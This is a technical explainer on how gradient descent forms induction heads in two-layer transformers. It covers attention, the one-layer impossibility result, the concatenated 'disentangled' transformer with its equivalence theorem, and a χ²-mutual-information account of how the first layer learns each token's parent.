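# How gradient descent forms induction heads in transformers with concatenated residual streams

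## Attention, induction heads and in-context Markov chains

An induction head is a component that forms inside transformers during training. It finds earlier occurrences of the current word and predicts that whatever followed them will follow again. For example, after "Mrs Dursley ... Mrs", it raises the probability of "Dursley". Building an induction head takes two layers. Researchers have understood the mechanism since 2021, at least in small models, but explaining why training produces it is harder. *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024) began a line of theory that explains this for a simplified two-layer transformer, whose layers append their outputs to a growing vector instead of adding them to one of fixed size.

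### Attention and the residual stream

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Theorists usually shrink the vocabulary to an alphabet of $S$ symbols and write a sequence of length $T$ as $s_1, \dots, s_T$. The simplest way to turn a token into numbers is a one-hot vector, which has $S$ entries, all zero except for a 1 in the token's slot. Two one-hot vectors have inner product 1 if their tokens are equal and 0 if they differ, and the average of several one-hot vectors gives the frequency of each token among them. Both facts are important for induction heads. Positions can also have one-hot vectors, so that the network's input includes each token's position as well as its identity.

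A transformer keeps a vector for each position, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and writes to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream in an ordinary transformer as the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Attention heads move information from one position to another. Full-size models alternate them with layers that process each position separately, but Elhage and colleagues left those layers out of most of their analysis, and the proofs also omit them.

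An attention head works in three steps. Write $h_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$, and let $A$ be a matrix of trainable weights. The head computes a score $h_i^\top A h_j$ for each pair of positions. A causal mask then discards every pair in which $j$ comes after $i$, since a model that predicts the next token must not have access to it. Finally the softmax function turns the remaining scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the head outputs the weighted average:

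$$w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(h_i^\top A h_j)}{\sum_{l \le i} \exp(h_i^\top A h_l)}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} w_{ij}\, h_j .$$

Position $i$ "attends" to position $j$ when $w_{ij}$ is large. If all scores are equal, as they are when $A$ is zero, the head returns the average of the vectors up to position $i$. If one score is much larger than the rest, the head in effect copies the vector at that position. The exponential makes the change from averaging to copying quick. For example, with scores 0, 0 and 3, the third position has 91% of the weight.

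The original definition in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) has more parts. It computes the scores from separate "query" and "key" vectors, rescales those scores, and uses them to average a third set of "value" vectors. Theorists often merge queries and keys into the single matrix $A$. Practitioners avoid this because it requires extra computation, as Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*.

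### The loss and its gradient

The model outputs a probability for each possible next token. The cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is about 0.69 nats if that probability was one half, and about 2.30 nats if the model guessed uniformly among ten tokens.

Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. Each step computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, and moves all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. The gradient depends only on how the loss behaves near the current weights, so it does not reflect a change that would reduce the loss only in combination with another change not yet made.

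In practice engineers estimate the gradient from a batch of examples, so it carries sampling noise. The proofs remove the noise by working with the population loss, the average over every sequence that the data distribution can produce:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f_\theta(s_{1:T})_{s_{T+1}}\right],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the trainable weights and $f_\theta(s_{1:T})_{s_{T+1}}$ for the probability that the model gives to the true next token. With this loss the starting weights and the step size fix the whole course of training, so one can hope to calculate it. The price is an idealisation: nobody trains a language model on infinitely many sequences per step.

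### Two heads in sequence

In the sequence D A B C A, the current token is the final A, and an induction head should predict B, the token that followed the earlier A.

| Position | Token | Copy after layer one | Does the copy equal the current token, A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | (no predecessor) | no |
| 2 | A | D | no |
| 3 | B | A | yes |
| 4 | C | B | no |
| 5 | A | C | no |

A previous-token head in the first layer attends from each position to the one before it and copies the token it finds there. Position 3 then holds both its own token, B, and the copied A. The induction head is in the second layer. At position 5, it compares the current token, A, with the copied tokens, finds a match at position 3, and returns the token at that position, B. This procedure does not depend on which tokens A and B are. Unlike a stored table of common word pairs, it works even for tokens that never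 occurred next to each other in training.

A single layer has no obvious way to do this. In the first layer, the score between positions 5 and 3 can depend only on what those positions hold at the start, an A and a B. Muşat and colleagues explain the need for a second layer by saying that these two tokens have no information in common yet. The last position could attend to the earlier A at position 2, but it would retrieve that A, not the B that follows it.

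*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves a formal version of this observation. In the paper's version of the task, the model must return, at every position, the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, or a special symbol if there was none. A one-layer transformer with $h$ heads, vectors of dimension $m$ and $p$ bits of numerical precision can solve this task for sequences of length $n$ only if the product $hmp$ grows at least in proportion to $n$, even with an alphabet of three symbols. A two-layer transformer needs only a constant number of heads, a constant dimension and about $\log n$ bits, so its $hmp$ can be exponentially smaller.

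The proof supposes that Alice holds $k$ bits $f_1, \dots, f_k$ and Bob holds an index $i^*$. Alice sends Bob one message, after which he must name the bit $f_{i^*}$. Because Alice doesn't know $i^*$, her message must contain at least $k$ bits. Their data can be interleaved into the sequence $e_1, f_1, e_2, f_2, \dots, e_k, f_k, ?$, where Bob sets $e_{i^*}$ to "?" and his other entries to 0. The token after the earlier "?" is $f_{i^*}$, so a transformer that solves the induction task outputs the bit Bob needs. In a single layer, each position's contribution to the final weighted average depends on its own content and on the last token, which both players know. Alice can therefore add up her half and send, for each head, one averaged vector and one total weight. This message takes on the order of $hmp$ bits, so $hmp$ must be at least on the order of $k$.

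The theorem concerns how model size must grow with context length to give exact answers on every input, so it doesn't rule out a wide one-layer model that does well on short sequences.

### Where induction heads turned up

Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic discovered induction heads in 2021 by taking apart small attention-only transformers. They found the heads only in models with at least two attention layers. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) then studied 34 transformers over the course of training. They counted a head as an induction head if, on a repeated sequence of random tokens, it attended to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raised that token's probability. Such heads formed abruptly, between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, in every model with more than one layer. In the same window the models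 became much better at using their context. The gap in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a passage grew from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4, and the training curve showed a visible bump. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models got better at completing "The Dursleys" and worse at "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had always preceded "Dursley" earlier in the passage.

Olsson and colleagues also ran an experiment that isolates what one-layer models lack. They gave each head one extra trainable number, which controls how each token's key vector is blended with that of the previous token. This blending does the job of a previous-token head, and with it even one-layer models became able to learn from context.

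It is less certain how much of a large model's behaviour depends on induction heads. Olsson and colleagues removed heads from small models and measured the effect, but their evidence for large models was mainly correlational. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) distinguishes induction heads from "function vector" heads, a correlated set that may account for learning from worked examples in a prompt. The finding that induction heads form abruptly has held up better. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) saw the abrupt change again in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, and could predict how many training steps would precede it from the number of sequences per step and their length. Model size made no significant difference.

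### Counting in the context

Natural language is too complex for a proof about training, so theorists replace it with data from a Markov chain, on which an induction head is close to the best possible predictor. A Markov chain is a random sequence in which each token depends only on the one before. Its transition matrix $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(s' \mid s)$ that $s'$ comes next when the current token is $s$.

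If every training sequence came from the same $\pi$, a model could store the matrix in its weights and look up the answer, with no need for attention. Nichani and colleagues, and independently Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, close off this route by drawing a new transition matrix for each sequence. Memorising is then useless. Under the symmetric priors in these papers, the average of $\pi(s' \mid s)$ over all possible matrices is $1/S$ for every pair of tokens, so a model that ignores everything except the current token can do no better than a uniform guess. All the usable information about this particular $\pi$ lies in the context, and the natural way to extract it is to count:

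$$\hat{\pi}(s' \mid s_T) = \frac{\text{number of times } s_T \text{ was followed by } s'}{\text{number of times } s_T \text{ was followed by anything}} .$$

If A has occurred three times before, followed twice by B and once by C, the estimate after another A is two thirds for B and one third for C. The two-layer circuit computes these estimates exactly once its attention is sharp. The second layer attends equally to all positions whose copied predecessor is A and averages the one-hot vectors there, which gives the frequency of each token after A. Edelman and colleagues call this a statistical induction head because it uses all the earlier occurrences, whereas Sanford and colleagues ask only for the latest. The impossibility proof also covers the statistical version, because the "?" in Alice and Bob's sequence occurs only once before the end, so the latest occurrence and the average give the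 same answer.

Counting is not quite optimal on short contexts. Edelman and colleagues show that when every possible row of $\pi$ is equally likely in advance, the best estimate adds 1 to each count and $S$ to the total. For the example above, with the alphabet A, B and C, that gives one half for B, one third for C and one sixth for A, whereas the raw frequencies give zero for A. The difference shrinks as the sequence grows. To keep a zero estimate from producing an infinite loss, Nichani and colleagues add a small constant to each predicted probability inside the logarithm. Even a predictor given $\pi$ cannot bring the loss below the average entropy of the transition probabilities, because the next token is still random.

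A cruder strategy is to count how often each token occurs in the context and ignore what came before it. This beats a uniform guess whenever some tokens are more common than others. Edelman and colleagues trained two-layer transformers whose loss plateaued at about the level of this strategy, then dropped quickly as they learned the right solution. Their one-layer transformers never learned it.

Transformers do learn this circuit, and it nearly solves the task, but that does not explain how gradient descent finds it. If the previous-token head has formed while the second layer's attention weights are still zero, every position holds a copy of its predecessor, but the second layer attends to all positions equally, so the prediction is still a crude token count. If instead the second layer is ready to match copies but the first layer's weights are zero, each position holds an average of everything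 up to that point. Far enough into the sequence, these averages are nearly identical, so the second layer has almost nothing to match. Nichani and colleagues find the same dependence in the gradient. In their model, the first layer's gradient is proportional to the second layer's initial strength, so the first layer does not change if that strength is zero. An account of training therefore has to explain why gradient descent, which follows only the local slope of the loss, assembles a circuit whose two halves are useless alone.

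## The transformer that concatenates layer outputs instead of adding them

Following the two halves of the circuit through training requires knowing which weights belong to which half. This is hard to tell in an ordinary transformer because every layer adds its output to the same vector, the residual stream. Suppose a token's starting vector has a 3 in one coordinate and the first layer adds a 2. The second layer receives a 5, and the weight that multiplies the 5 acts on both the token's starting value and the first layer's output.

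The coordinates of the residual stream have no fixed meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would not change the model's behaviour. Layers can avoid interfering with each other by using different subspaces (sets of directions within the vector), and a single head often needs only 64 dimensions. But large models have too few dimensions to give every component its own. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons erase what earlier layers wrote.

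The algebra shows what this means for an induction head. Let $x_i$ be the vector with which position $i$ starts, $a_i$ the first head's weighted average at that position, and $V$ its value matrix, so that the residual stream after layer one is $x_i + V a_i$. If the second layer has query matrix $Q$ and key matrix $K$, its score for positions $i$ and $j$ is

$$(x_i + Va_i)^\top QK^\top (x_j + Va_j) = x_i^\top QK^\top x_j + x_i^\top QK^\top V a_j + a_i^\top V^\top QK^\top x_j + a_i^\top V^\top QK^\top V a_j .$$

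Elhage and colleagues use this kind of expansion to analyze trained models. The induction head needs the second term, which compares what position $i$ started with to what the first head copied into position $j$. But all four terms contain the same $QK^\top$, so a training step that strengthens the second term will usually change the other three as well.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found a side effect of this sharing in a trained model. Their one-layer transformer has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a residual stream of width 256. They multiplied out the weights on the direct path from each input token to each possible next token. The largest such weight from the token "IN" raises the probability of "utions", although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. They think weights like this arise because the model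 compresses many connections into few dimensions.

### Separate slots for each output

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, removed the overlap by giving each head's output its own slots. They wanted to convert a trained transformer automatically into a readable Python program. In their basic model, the vector at each position encodes a list of variables, each with $k$ possible values. The list starts with only the token and the position. Each head selects one variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value, and appends its output to the vector as a new variable. Appending is the same as adding vectors that have been padded with zeros so that they don't overlap. The idea of dedicated slots came from Tracr, a compiler that turns hand-written programs into transformer weights.

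One of the small models that Friedman and colleagues trained contains an induction circuit, which finds the number that followed an earlier occurrence of the same letter. In these discrete models, however, each head attends to exactly one position, and training adjusts probabilities over possible weights instead of the weights themselves.

Nichani and colleagues kept the concatenation but went back to softmax attention and real-valued weights. They call the result a disentangled transformer. Position $i$ starts with the one-hot vector of its token, followed by the one-hot vector of its position:

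$$\tilde h_i^{(0)} = [\,e_{s_i},\, e_i\,], \qquad d_0 = S + T .$$

Layer $l$ has $m_l$ heads. Head $r$ has a single square matrix $\tilde A_r^{(l)}$ in place of a query and a key matrix, and computes its scores and softmax weights $w_{ij}$ from it in the usual way. The layer then appends the heads' averages to what was already there:

$$\tilde a_{i,r} = \sum_{j \le i} w_{ij}\, \tilde h_j^{(l-1)}, \qquad \tilde h_i^{(l)} = [\,\tilde h_i^{(l-1)},\, \tilde a_{i,1},\, \dots,\, \tilde a_{i,m_l}\,] .$$

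Each average has the same dimension as the vectors it averages, so the width after layer $l$ is $d_l = (1 + m_l)\, d_{l-1}$. After the last layer $L$, an output matrix $\tilde W_O$ turns $\tilde h_i^{(L)}$ into the prediction.

The model has no value matrices because it doesn't need them. A value matrix transforms the vectors before the head averages them, but transforming the average gives the same result, so a later matrix that uses the average can include the transformation. Nichani and colleagues describe the output matrix as absorbing the value matrices. In a model with several layers, the later attention matrices absorb them too, as the proof below shows.

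Other papers have changed the details. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) uses concatenated outputs but keeps separate query, key and value matrices. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) starts with only the token's one-hot vector and makes the scores depend on the distance $i - j$ through a learned table. Each head also appends $d_R$ dimensions for information about distance, so with $H_l$ heads the width becomes $d_l = d_{l-1} + H_l(d_{l-1} + d_R)$.

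### What each block of the attention matrix compares

With 10 tokens, 20 positions and one head per layer, the sizes in Nichani and colleagues' main experiments, the vector at each position has 30 entries at the start, 60 after the first layer and 120 after the second. The 60 entries after the first layer consist of four groups:

- 10 for the position's own token
- 20 for its own position
- 10 for the token that the first head copied
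- 20 for the position from which it copied that token

(If the first head spreads its attention, the last two groups hold averages instead.) The second head then appends its own average of all 60.

The first attention matrix is 30 × 30 and has four blocks: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. A previous-token head uses only the position-with-position block. It needs a large weight wherever $j = i - 1$, whatever the tokens are.

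D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion (2025), in *Selective Induction Heads*, give an example that uses two blocks at once. In their data the transition matrix is the same for every sequence, but each token depends on the one $k$ steps back, and $k$ varies from sequence to sequence. They construct the first layer by hand, with the logarithms of the transition probabilities in the token–token block. The position–position block contains a large positive number for every possible value of $k$ and a large negative number for every other distance. The softmax exponentiates the sum of the two blocks' contributions to the score, so the head puts almost no attention on impossible distances and divides the rest among the possible ones in proportion to the probability of moving from the token at $j$ to the token at $i$.

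The second attention matrix is 60 × 60 and has 16 blocks. Its rows correspond to what the current position $i$ holds and its columns to what position $j$ holds. In the earlier sequence D A B C A, if the first layer is a perfect previous-token head, position 5 holds its own token A, its own position 5, the copied token C and the copied position 4. The table shows where position 5 would attend if one block were a large multiple of the identity matrix, which gives exact matches high scores, and all the others were zero.

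| Position 5 contributes | Position $j$ contributes | Size of block | Position 5 attends to |
|---|---|---|---|
| own token (A) | own token | 10 × 10 | 2 and 5, the two As |
| own token (A) | copied token | 10 × 10 | 3, the B that follows an A |
| copied token (C) | own token | 10 × 10 | 4, the C |
| copied token (C) | copied token | 10 × 10 | 5, the only position that follows a C |
| copied position (4) | own position | 20 × 20 | 4 |

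The second row is the induction head. Its block contains 100 of the matrix's 3,600 weights and is the only block that grows large when Nichani and colleagues train the whole matrix. Half of the 16 blocks pair a token with a position. A large weight in one of these blocks would make the head attend to, say, position 7 whenever the current token is A, which doesn't help if the tokens differ from one sequence to the next.

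The four terms of the expansion for the ordinary transformer correspond to the four quarters of this matrix, and the induction block is in the top right quarter. Unlike those terms, each quarter has its own weights, so gradient descent can change one without changing the others.

### The equivalence theorem

Nichani and colleagues prove that this change of architecture doesn't alter what attention-only transformers can compute. For any ordinary attention-only transformer, of any width $d$, some disentangled transformer with the same depth and number of heads gives the same output for every input sequence. Conversely, for any disentangled transformer, some ordinary one of width $d_L$, with the same depth and number of heads, gives the same output.

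To prove the first direction, one finds a matrix $Z^{(l)}$ for each layer that converts the wide vector into the narrow one. The ordinary transformer starts from $h_i^{(0)} = E e_{s_i} + P e_i$, where the columns of $E$ are the token vectors and those of $P$ the position vectors. Placing the two matrices side by side gives

$$Z^{(0)} = [\,E,\; P\,], \qquad h_i^{(0)} = Z^{(0)}\, \tilde h_i^{(0)} .$$

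For the later layers, define

$$Z^{(l)} = [\,Z^{(l-1)},\; V_1^{(l)} Z^{(l-1)},\; \dots,\; V_{m_l}^{(l)} Z^{(l-1)}\,] .$$

The claim is that $h_i^{(l)} = Z^{(l)} \tilde h_i^{(l)}$ at every layer. Suppose it holds at layer $l-1$, and write $Z$ for $Z^{(l-1)}$. Head $r$ of the ordinary transformer computes the score

$$h_i^\top Q_r K_r^\top h_j = (Z \tilde h_i)^\top Q_r K_r^\top (Z \tilde h_j) = \tilde h_i^\top \left( Z^\top Q_r K_r^\top Z \right) \tilde h_j .$$

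So if the disentangled transformer uses $\tilde A_r^{(l)} = Z^\top Q_r K_r^\top Z$, it gets the same score for every pair of positions, and therefore the same softmax weights. (The appendix to Nichani and colleagues' paper prints $V$ instead of $K$ in this definition. That must be a slip, because value matrices play no part in a head's own scores, and the later steps of the same proof have $K$.)

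With the same weights, the ordinary head adds $V_r \sum_j w_{ij} h_j = V_r Z\, \tilde a_{i,r}$ to the residual stream. Summing over the heads gives

$$h_i^{(l)} = Z\, \tilde h_i^{(l-1)} + \sum_{r} V_r Z\, \tilde a_{i,r} = Z^{(l)}\, \tilde h_i^{(l)},$$

since $\tilde h_i^{(l)}$ is the old vector followed by the averages $\tilde a_{i,r}$, and $Z^{(l)}$ has a matching block for each. This completes the induction. At the end, $\tilde W_O = W_O Z^{(L)}$ makes the outputs equal.

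For two layers with one head each, $Z^{(1)} = [E, P, VE, VP]$, and the induction block of the second attention matrix is $E^\top Q K^\top V E$. Read from right to left, this product turns the copied token into its narrow vector, applies the first head's value matrix, and compares the result with the current token's vector using the second head's keys and queries. The first layer's value matrix is therefore part of the second layer's attention matrix. The arbitrary rotation of the residual stream also disappears, because rotating $E$, $P$ and all the other matrices together leaves every $\tilde A$ and $\tilde W_O$ unchanged.

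The converse uses Friedman and colleagues' observation about padding with zeros. The ordinary transformer has width $d_L$, and its embeddings put the token's one-hot vector in the first $S$ slots, the position's in the next $T$, and zeros in the rest. Each head's query matrix is $\tilde A_r^{(l)}$ padded with zeros, and its key matrix is an identity matrix padded in the same way. Its value matrix moves the average from the first $d_{l-1}$ slots to the $r$-th free block of that size. These slots are still zero, so adding the average there has the same effect as appending it. The paper gives the block size as $d_l$, which is apparently another slip, since the last layer's output would then lie beyond the end of the vector.

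### What the equivalence leaves out

A disentangled transformer can imitate an ordinary one of any width, but an ordinary transformer is only guaranteed to imitate a disentangled one if it has width $d_L$, which is 120 in the example. With one head per layer, this width doubles at each layer, so ten layers would take it from 30 to 30,720. With 12 heads per layer, it grows thirteenfold at each layer and would be about $7 \times 10^{14}$ after 12 layers. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025), which uses a similar architecture to study networks that process graphs, notes this exponential growth. Friedman and colleagues avoid it because each of their heads copies one variable instead of the whole vector, so their width is $(2 + LH)k$ for $L$ layers of $H$ heads, or $146k$ for 12 layers of 12 heads.

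*Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* cites the theorem as showing that the disentangled architecture retains the representational power of the standard one. This is true only if the standard transformer can be arbitrarily wide. At a fixed width $d$, the matrices $Z^\top Q K^\top Z$ have rank at most $d$, so an ordinary transformer with $d = 16$ translates into a 60 × 60 attention matrix of rank at most 16, whose blocks cannot vary independently. Muşat and colleagues, who also concatenate, compare the disentangled model to an ordinary one with a very wide residual stream, whose different activations are almost orthogonal. This is a reasonable approximation for a two-layer model with a small alphabet, but a deep language model has far too few dimensions for this.

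D'Angelo and Flammarion cite the equivalence for their version, which uses relative distances. Nichani and colleagues prove it for absolute positions, so the relative-distance version needs a separate argument, though perhaps not a difficult one.

Translating a trained model into the wide form does not make it easy to read, either. Turner and colleagues rewrote their model with one-hot inputs for 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions, using the same first step as the proof. Each head's attention matrix became 5,120 × 5,120, with about 26 million entries, all computed from two 256 × 64 matrices and the embeddings. They also replaced the layer that processes each position separately, and the whole model grew from 2.9 million weights to about 331 million. Removing the 70% of these weights with the least effect on the output worsened performance by only 0.01 nats, but about 100 million remained.

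The blocks of a disentangled transformer are easier to interpret when gradient descent has trained them directly, because no weight then has to be large merely as a by-product of others. Turner and colleagues similarly see no reason why the link from "IN" to "utions" would have become large if training had set it independently. But two models that can compute the same functions may therefore learn different weights, and the theorem doesn't cover training. Nichani and colleagues give the theorem as their reason for studying the disentangled transformer, yet their proof starts the first layer's attention matrix at zero. If that matrix were split into separate query and key matrices, both starting at zero, neither would have a gradient and both would stay at zero.

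## How the first layer's gradient finds each token's parent

One half of the induction circuit has to form while the other half hardly works. Nichani and colleagues prove that this can happen in a reduced model of the disentangled transformer. They train only two blocks, the first layer's position–position block $A^{(1)}$ and the second layer's induction block $A^{(2)}$. All other weights stay fixed, and the model's prediction is the average of the tokens' one-hot vectors, weighted by the second layer's attention. In their data, a fixed causal graph determines which earlier position, if any, each position depends on. That earlier position is called its parent, and each position has at most one. In a Markov chain, the parent is the previous position. A position without a parent is called a root. Nichani and colleagues draw each root's token from the long-run token frequencies under $\pi$,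 except for the last token of the sequence, which is uniformly random.

### Training one layer at a time

The paper's Algorithm 1 has three steps:

1. Set $A^{(1)} = 0$ and $A^{(2)} = \beta_0 I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\beta_0$ is a small positive number.
2. Take $\tau_1$ gradient steps on $A^{(1)}$ with learning rate $\eta_1$, leaving $A^{(2)}$ alone.
3. Take $\tau_2$ gradient steps on $A^{(2)}$ with learning rate $\eta_2$, leaving $A^{(1)}$ where it ended up.

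Both stages use the population loss. The order is the analyst's choice, not something that gradient descent arrives at by itself.

At the start, every position holds an average of all the tokens up to that point. The second layer gives slightly more attention to positions whose average contains more of the current token. The strength of this preference is set by $\beta_0$, which the proof requires to be at most a constant times $T_{\text{eff}}^{-3/2}$, where $T_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective sequence length (the length $T$ divided by the largest number of leaves in any tree of the causal graph). For a Markov chain $T_{\text{eff}} = T$, so with 1,000 tokens the limit is around 0.00003, ignoring the constant. With $\beta_0$ this small, the model's predictions are almost exactly the token frequencies in the context.

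### Mutual information and the parent

How could anyone find the parents from the data? One way is to measure how strongly each pair of tokens depends on each other. For random variables $Y$ and $Z$, and a convex function $f$ with $f(1) = 0$, the $f$-mutual information is

$$I_f(Y;Z) = \sum_{y,z} P(y)P(z)\, f\!\left(\frac{P(y,z)}{P(y)P(z)}\right).$$

The ratio compares how often $y$ and $z$ occur together with how often they would if they were independent. Taking $f(x) = x \log x$ gives the usual mutual information. Taking $f(x) = (x-1)^2$ gives the χ²-mutual information, which simplifies to

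$$I_{\chi^2}(Y;Z) = \sum_{y,z} \frac{P(y,z)^2}{P(y)P(z)} - 1 .$$

The $\chi^2$ mutual information is zero when the variables are independent. Suppose two tokens are each A or B with equal probability, and agree 80% of the time. The ratio of the joint probability to the product of the marginals is 1.6 for the two pairs that agree and 0.4 for the two that don't. Both ratios differ from 1 by 0.6, so each of the four pairs contributes $\tfrac14 \times 0.6^2$ and the total is 0.36.

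By the data processing inequality, if $W$ is related to $Z$ only through $Y$, then $I_f(W;Z) \le I_f(Y;Z)$. Given the transition matrix $\pi$, any earlier token in the causal graph, such as a grandparent or sibling, can be related to token $i$ only through $i$'s parent. Only $i$'s descendants can be related to it in another way, and they all come after $i$. So no earlier token has more mutual information with token $i$ than $i$'s parent does.

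This suggests what Nichani and colleagues call the oracle algorithm. For each position $i$, the algorithm computes the mutual information between token $i$ and each earlier token, conditional on $\pi$. If all these values are zero, $i$ is a root. Otherwise, its parent is the earlier token with the highest mutual information.

The idea dates to 1968, when Chow and Liu, in *Approximating Discrete Probability Distributions with Dependence Trees*, gave a method for approximating a distribution over many variables by one whose dependences form a tree. The method, as described in *Near-Optimal Learning of Tree-Structured Distributions by Chow-Liu* (2020), weights each pair of variables by their mutual information in the sample and finds the spanning tree with the greatest total weight. If the data come from a tree, the probability of recovering that tree tends to 1 as the sample grows. Nichani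 and colleagues point out that the oracle algorithm is a special case of this method. Because the order of the positions is known and every edge runs forwards, no choice of parents can create a loop, so the algorithm can choose each position's parent separately.

### What more attention does to the loss

The first layer's gradient ranks positions in much the same way. The derivation below follows the heuristic one in the paper's appendix.

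Let $w_{ij}$ be the attention that position $i$ pays to position $j$ in the first layer, which is the softmax of row $i$ of $A^{(1)}$. If the current token is $s$, the second layer's score for position $i$ is $\beta_0 z_i$, where

$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} w_{ij}\, \mathbf 1[s_j = s]$$

is the fraction of $s$ in the mixture that position $i$ has copied. (The symbol $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.) For small $\beta_0$, $e^{\beta_0 z_i}$ is about $1 + \beta_0 z_i$, so position $i$ receives attention of about $\frac1T\left(1 + \beta_0 (z_i - \bar z)\right)$, with $\bar z$ the average of the $z_i$. The predicted probability of token $s'$ is the total attention on positions that contain $s'$:

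$$f(s') \approx \hat\mu(s') + \frac{\beta_0}{T} \sum_i \left(\mathbf 1[s_i = s'] - \hat\mu(s')\right) z_i ,$$

where $\hat\mu(s')$ is the frequency of $s'$ in the context.

Now increase one weight $w_{ij}$ by a small amount $\delta$. This has an effect only if $s_j$ is the same as the current token. In that case position $i$ gets a little more of the second layer's attention, so the prediction for the token at $i$ rises by $\frac{\beta_0\delta}{T}(1 - \hat\mu(s_i))$ and the prediction for every other token $s'$ falls by $\frac{\beta_0\delta}{T}\hat\mu(s')$. The loss is $-\sum_{s'} \pi(s' \mid s)\log f(s')$, so a change in $f(s')$ counts $\pi(s' \mid s)/\hat\mu(s')$ times. Adding everything up, the loss falls by

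$$\frac{\beta_0 \delta}{T}\left(\frac{\pi(s_i \mid s_j)}{\hat\mu(s_i)} - 1\right).$$

Suppose position $j$ contains A and position $i$ contains B. If B makes up 20% of all tokens but follows A 60% of the time, the ratio is 60/20 = 3, and having $i$ attend to $j$ helps. If B follows A only 10% of the time, the ratio is 10/20 = 1/2, and having $i$ attend to $j$ hurts.

What remains is to average over sequences. In the paper's task the last token is uniformly random, so it equals $s_j$ with probability $1/S$. In a long sequence $\hat\mu$ is close to $\mu_\pi$, the stationary distribution of the chain (the long-run frequency of each token). The average benefit is therefore $\frac{\beta_0}{ST}\, g_{ij}$, where

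$$g_{ij} = \mathbb E\left[\frac{\pi(s_i \mid s_j)}{\mu_\pi(s_i)}\right] - 1 .$$

The expectation is over both $\pi$ and the sequence. For a given $\pi$, each pair of values $(s, s')$ contributes the ratio $\pi(s' \mid s)/\mu_\pi(s')$ times the probability that position $j$ holds $s$ and position $i$ holds $s'$.

Attention weights must sum to 1, so the model cannot really increase one of them alone. The softmax Jacobian $J(w) = \operatorname{diag}(w) - ww^\top$ accounts for this. With it, the gradient for row $i$ is the formula that Nichani and colleagues state as Lemma 3:

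$$\nabla_{A^{(1)}_i} L = -\frac{\beta_0}{ST}\, J(w_i)\left(g_i + O(T_{\text{eff}}^{-1/2})\right).$$

The error term covers both the linear approximation and the difference between $\hat\mu$ and $\mu_\pi$.

### Why the parent has the largest value

If $j$ is the parent of $i$, then $P(s_j = s, s_i = s') = \mu_\pi(s)\,\pi(s' \mid s)$, and

$$g_{i,p(i)} = \mathbb E_\pi\left[\sum_{s,s'} \frac{\mu_\pi(s)\, \pi(s' \mid s)^2}{\mu_\pi(s')}\right] - 1 .$$

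This equals the χ²-mutual information between a token and its parent, conditional on $\pi$. The transition probability is squared because it is used twice, once to generate the token at $i$ from its parent and once to generate the token that the model has to predict. The division by $\mu_\pi(s')$ comes from differentiating the logarithm in the loss. If the last token were drawn from $\mu_\pi$ instead of uniformly, common tokens would have extra weight, and $g$ at the parent would in general no longer equal the χ²-mutual information.

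The χ² version follows from the cross-entropy loss and the design of the task. In *Transformers Provably Learn Directed Acyclic Graphs via Kernel-Guided Mutual Information*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) instead train an attention layer directly to maximise an information measure, so they can choose $f$. Their findings suggest that χ² may not be the most effective choice.

If $i$ is a root, $s_i is independent of every earlier token given $\pi$. The expected ratio is then 1 and $g_{ij} = 0$ for every earlier $j$, so no earlier position has an advantage. For the same reason, $g_{ij} = 0$ when $i$ is not a root and $j$ is in a different tree of the graph.

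The remaining case is a position $j$ in the same tree that is neither the parent nor $i$ itself. Here $g_{ij}$ is not a mutual information. It measures how well the pair $(s_j, s_i)$ fits the one-step transition probabilities, and for a particular $\pi$ it can even be negative. Nichani and colleagues bound it using the inequality $ab \le \frac12(a^2 + b^2)$ on the contribution of each pair of values, with

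$$a = \sqrt{\frac{\mu_\pi(s)}{\mu_\pi(s')}}\;\pi(s' \mid s), \qquad b = \frac{P(s_j = s,\, s_i = s')}{\sqrt{\mu_\pi(s)\,\mu_\pi(s')}} .$$

The squares add up to the two χ²-mutual informations, apart from the constants:

$$g_{ij} \le \tfrac12\, I_{\chi^2}(s_i; s_{p(i)} \mid \pi) + \tfrac12\, I_{\chi^2}(s_i; s_j \mid \pi) .$$

By the data processing inequality, the second term is no larger than the first, so $g_{ij} \le g_{i,p(i)}$.

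To rule out ties, the proof needs a strict version of the inequality. Dobrushin's coefficient, $\alpha$, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the entries of the two rows of $\pi$ that differ most. Each additional step along the tree multiplies the mutual information by at most $\alpha$. According to *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks* (2015), $\alpha$ bounds the shrinkage for every $f$-divergence, though the true shrinkage is typically faster.

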